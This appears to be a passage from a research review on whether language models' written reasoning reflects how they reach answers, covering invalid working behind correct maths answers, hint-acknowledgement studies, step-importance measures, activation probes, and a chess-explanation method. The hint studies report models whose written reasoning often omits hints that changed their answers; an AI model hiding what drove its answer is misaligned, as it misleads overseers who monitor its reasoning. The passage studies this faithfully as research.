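Puduppully and colleagues found a similar gap between correct answers and valid working in school mathematics. They generated problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use, and trained models on valid working for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, the models got 58% right, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of the invalid cases had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a model can use the wrong one and still get the right total.

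Models trained on working from other problems did much worse here than in the mazes. They solved 82% of problems in the familiar range, but only about 20% of those with 15 operations. A model trained on the right working solved 98.8% of these longer problems, and always answering zero would get about 15%. So the content of the working mattered a lot on long problems. These models were tiny and knew only one task, so the percentages may not carry over to large reasoning models. Puduppully and colleagues stress that invalid working doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

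### What determined the answer

Researchers can add something to a large model's prompt to influence its answer, then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to an answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of written reasoning that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. According to Young, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

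A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgements in their final answers, although a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier research, Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

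In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step without planting anything in the working. They had a model finish its solution 50 times from each point and calculated the share of attempts that reached its original answer. A step's importance is the share after the step minus the share before it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first instance made no difference, but the second led to a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%.

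Important steps, which changed the share by more than ten percentage points, were rare, making up 1.8% of steps in one set of solutions. Du and colleagues trained language models to identify these steps from the text alone. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of the steps these models ranked highest were important, close to the limit set by noise in the measurements. In correct solutions, the figure was only 8–16%, although about 72% was possible. A reader of a successful solution may therefore have trouble telling which steps mattered. A necessary step can also score zero on this measure if the model that wrote the solution would have written something equivalent anyway.

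Hints also made important steps less common. On questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, 58% of a model's responses contained at least one important step. When Du and colleagues added a hint suggesting an answer, the share fell to 15%, so in most cases the model was heading for the same answer whatever it wrote next.

### Computation that the text leaves out

When a model's extended reasoning was turned on, the share of responses in which it was likely to be right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe the problems in those cases as "effectively solved before the response begins". But the model writes a full solution every time they take this measurement, so a high figure may only mean that it can reliably work out the answer.

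Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Reasoning Theater*, using probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity. On questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than a monitor reading the text. Stopping the model once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on these questions with similar accuracy. The cut was at most 30% on difficult science questions, so more of the working seems to have been needed there. Passages where a model changes course appeared almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift, which suggests that those passages reflect real changes.

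An answer that is available early isn't evidence of a plan, because it may come from memory. Puduppully and colleagues' experiment comes closer to providing such evidence. Their models answered 82–96% of problems that required five to seven operations while writing out the working for an unrelated problem, so they must have done the relevant calculation internally. However, the extra tokens may have given them more computation to do it with.

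GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct plays chess by writing only its moves, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* cites a rating of about 1,700 for it. Its play could come from look-ahead or from familiar patterns, and finding out which would take experiments like those on Leela. Even if such experiments recovered a plan, the model's move might not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that Leela sometimes overrides a winning move that its middle layers rank first.

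### Testing an explanation on new positions

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how a program chose its move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, October 2026) proposed scoring explanations by whether their ideas carry over to new positions. Press and Golubev state that this score doesn't measure the engine's internal reasoning.

The 100 positions come from master games, and in each one the best move keeps a modest advantage while a weaker move loses it. Stockfish plays out several lines after each move, stopping at positions with no immediate tactics. A language model receives four of the resulting positions for each move and writes a short program to detect an idea, such as a passed pawn, that is present after the best move and absent after the weaker one.

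The test uses 24 new positions. Eight follow the best move, eight follow the weaker move, and eight are near misses, which start along a good line but lose the advantage later. An explanation's score is its lowest accuracy among the three groups. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the first two groups perfectly, but it scores 0 if the pawn is still there in every near miss.

When Press and Golubev asked eight language models directly for such ideas, the average score was 0.079. Their own method, BinProp, starts by having a language model propose 100 general ideas, one at a time. A program checks each against 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, the player is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 0.56. BinProp discards ideas with a gap of 0.01 or less, along with most that overlap heavily with a better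 one.

To explain a move, BinProp compares the lines that follow it with the lines that follow the alternative. For each idea, it calculates how often it appears in the first set and how often it is absent from the second, then multiplies the lower figure by the gap. If a material lead were present in three of four positions after the best move and absent from two of four after the weaker one, and the gap were 0.56, its rank would be 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28. BinProp picks the three highest-ranked ideas, and a language model puts them into words.

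| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |
| Average | 0.079 | 0.235 |

The average nearly tripled, and BinProp also improved all eight models' scores in Go. But a rule that answered randomly for every position would average about 0.35, more than any model achieved. Real ideas tend to be present in nearly all of a group of related positions or in none, which often produces a score near zero. So an idea might score higher just because it varies more from board to board.

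Two other results suggest that the score does measure something useful. The higher a set of ideas scored, the more often its ranking of two lines matched Stockfish's, with a correlation of 0.66. Fifteen chess masters preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, although the 95% interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, which would mean no preference.

The near misses help weed out explanations that are merely persuasive, which was Kulveit's worry about selected lines of play. But BinProp uses only the positions and Stockfish's scores for them, so it would give the same explanation for any engine that produced the same lines and scores, however that engine computed them.

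### How much of a tree's readability survives

A person can follow a language model's written reasoning one step at a time, as with a search tree, and in chess or mathematics can often check each step. But Stockfish's code guarantees that its search determines its move. Language models have no such guarantee, so the search a model writes out can agree with its move without being the reason for it.

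Researchers therefore have to establish the connection by experiment, and results so far differ widely between models and tasks. External search avoids much of this difficulty. In Schultz and colleagues' version, ordinary code chooses the move from recorded visits and values, so a reader can trace the choice to the language model's estimates, though not to the reasons for them.
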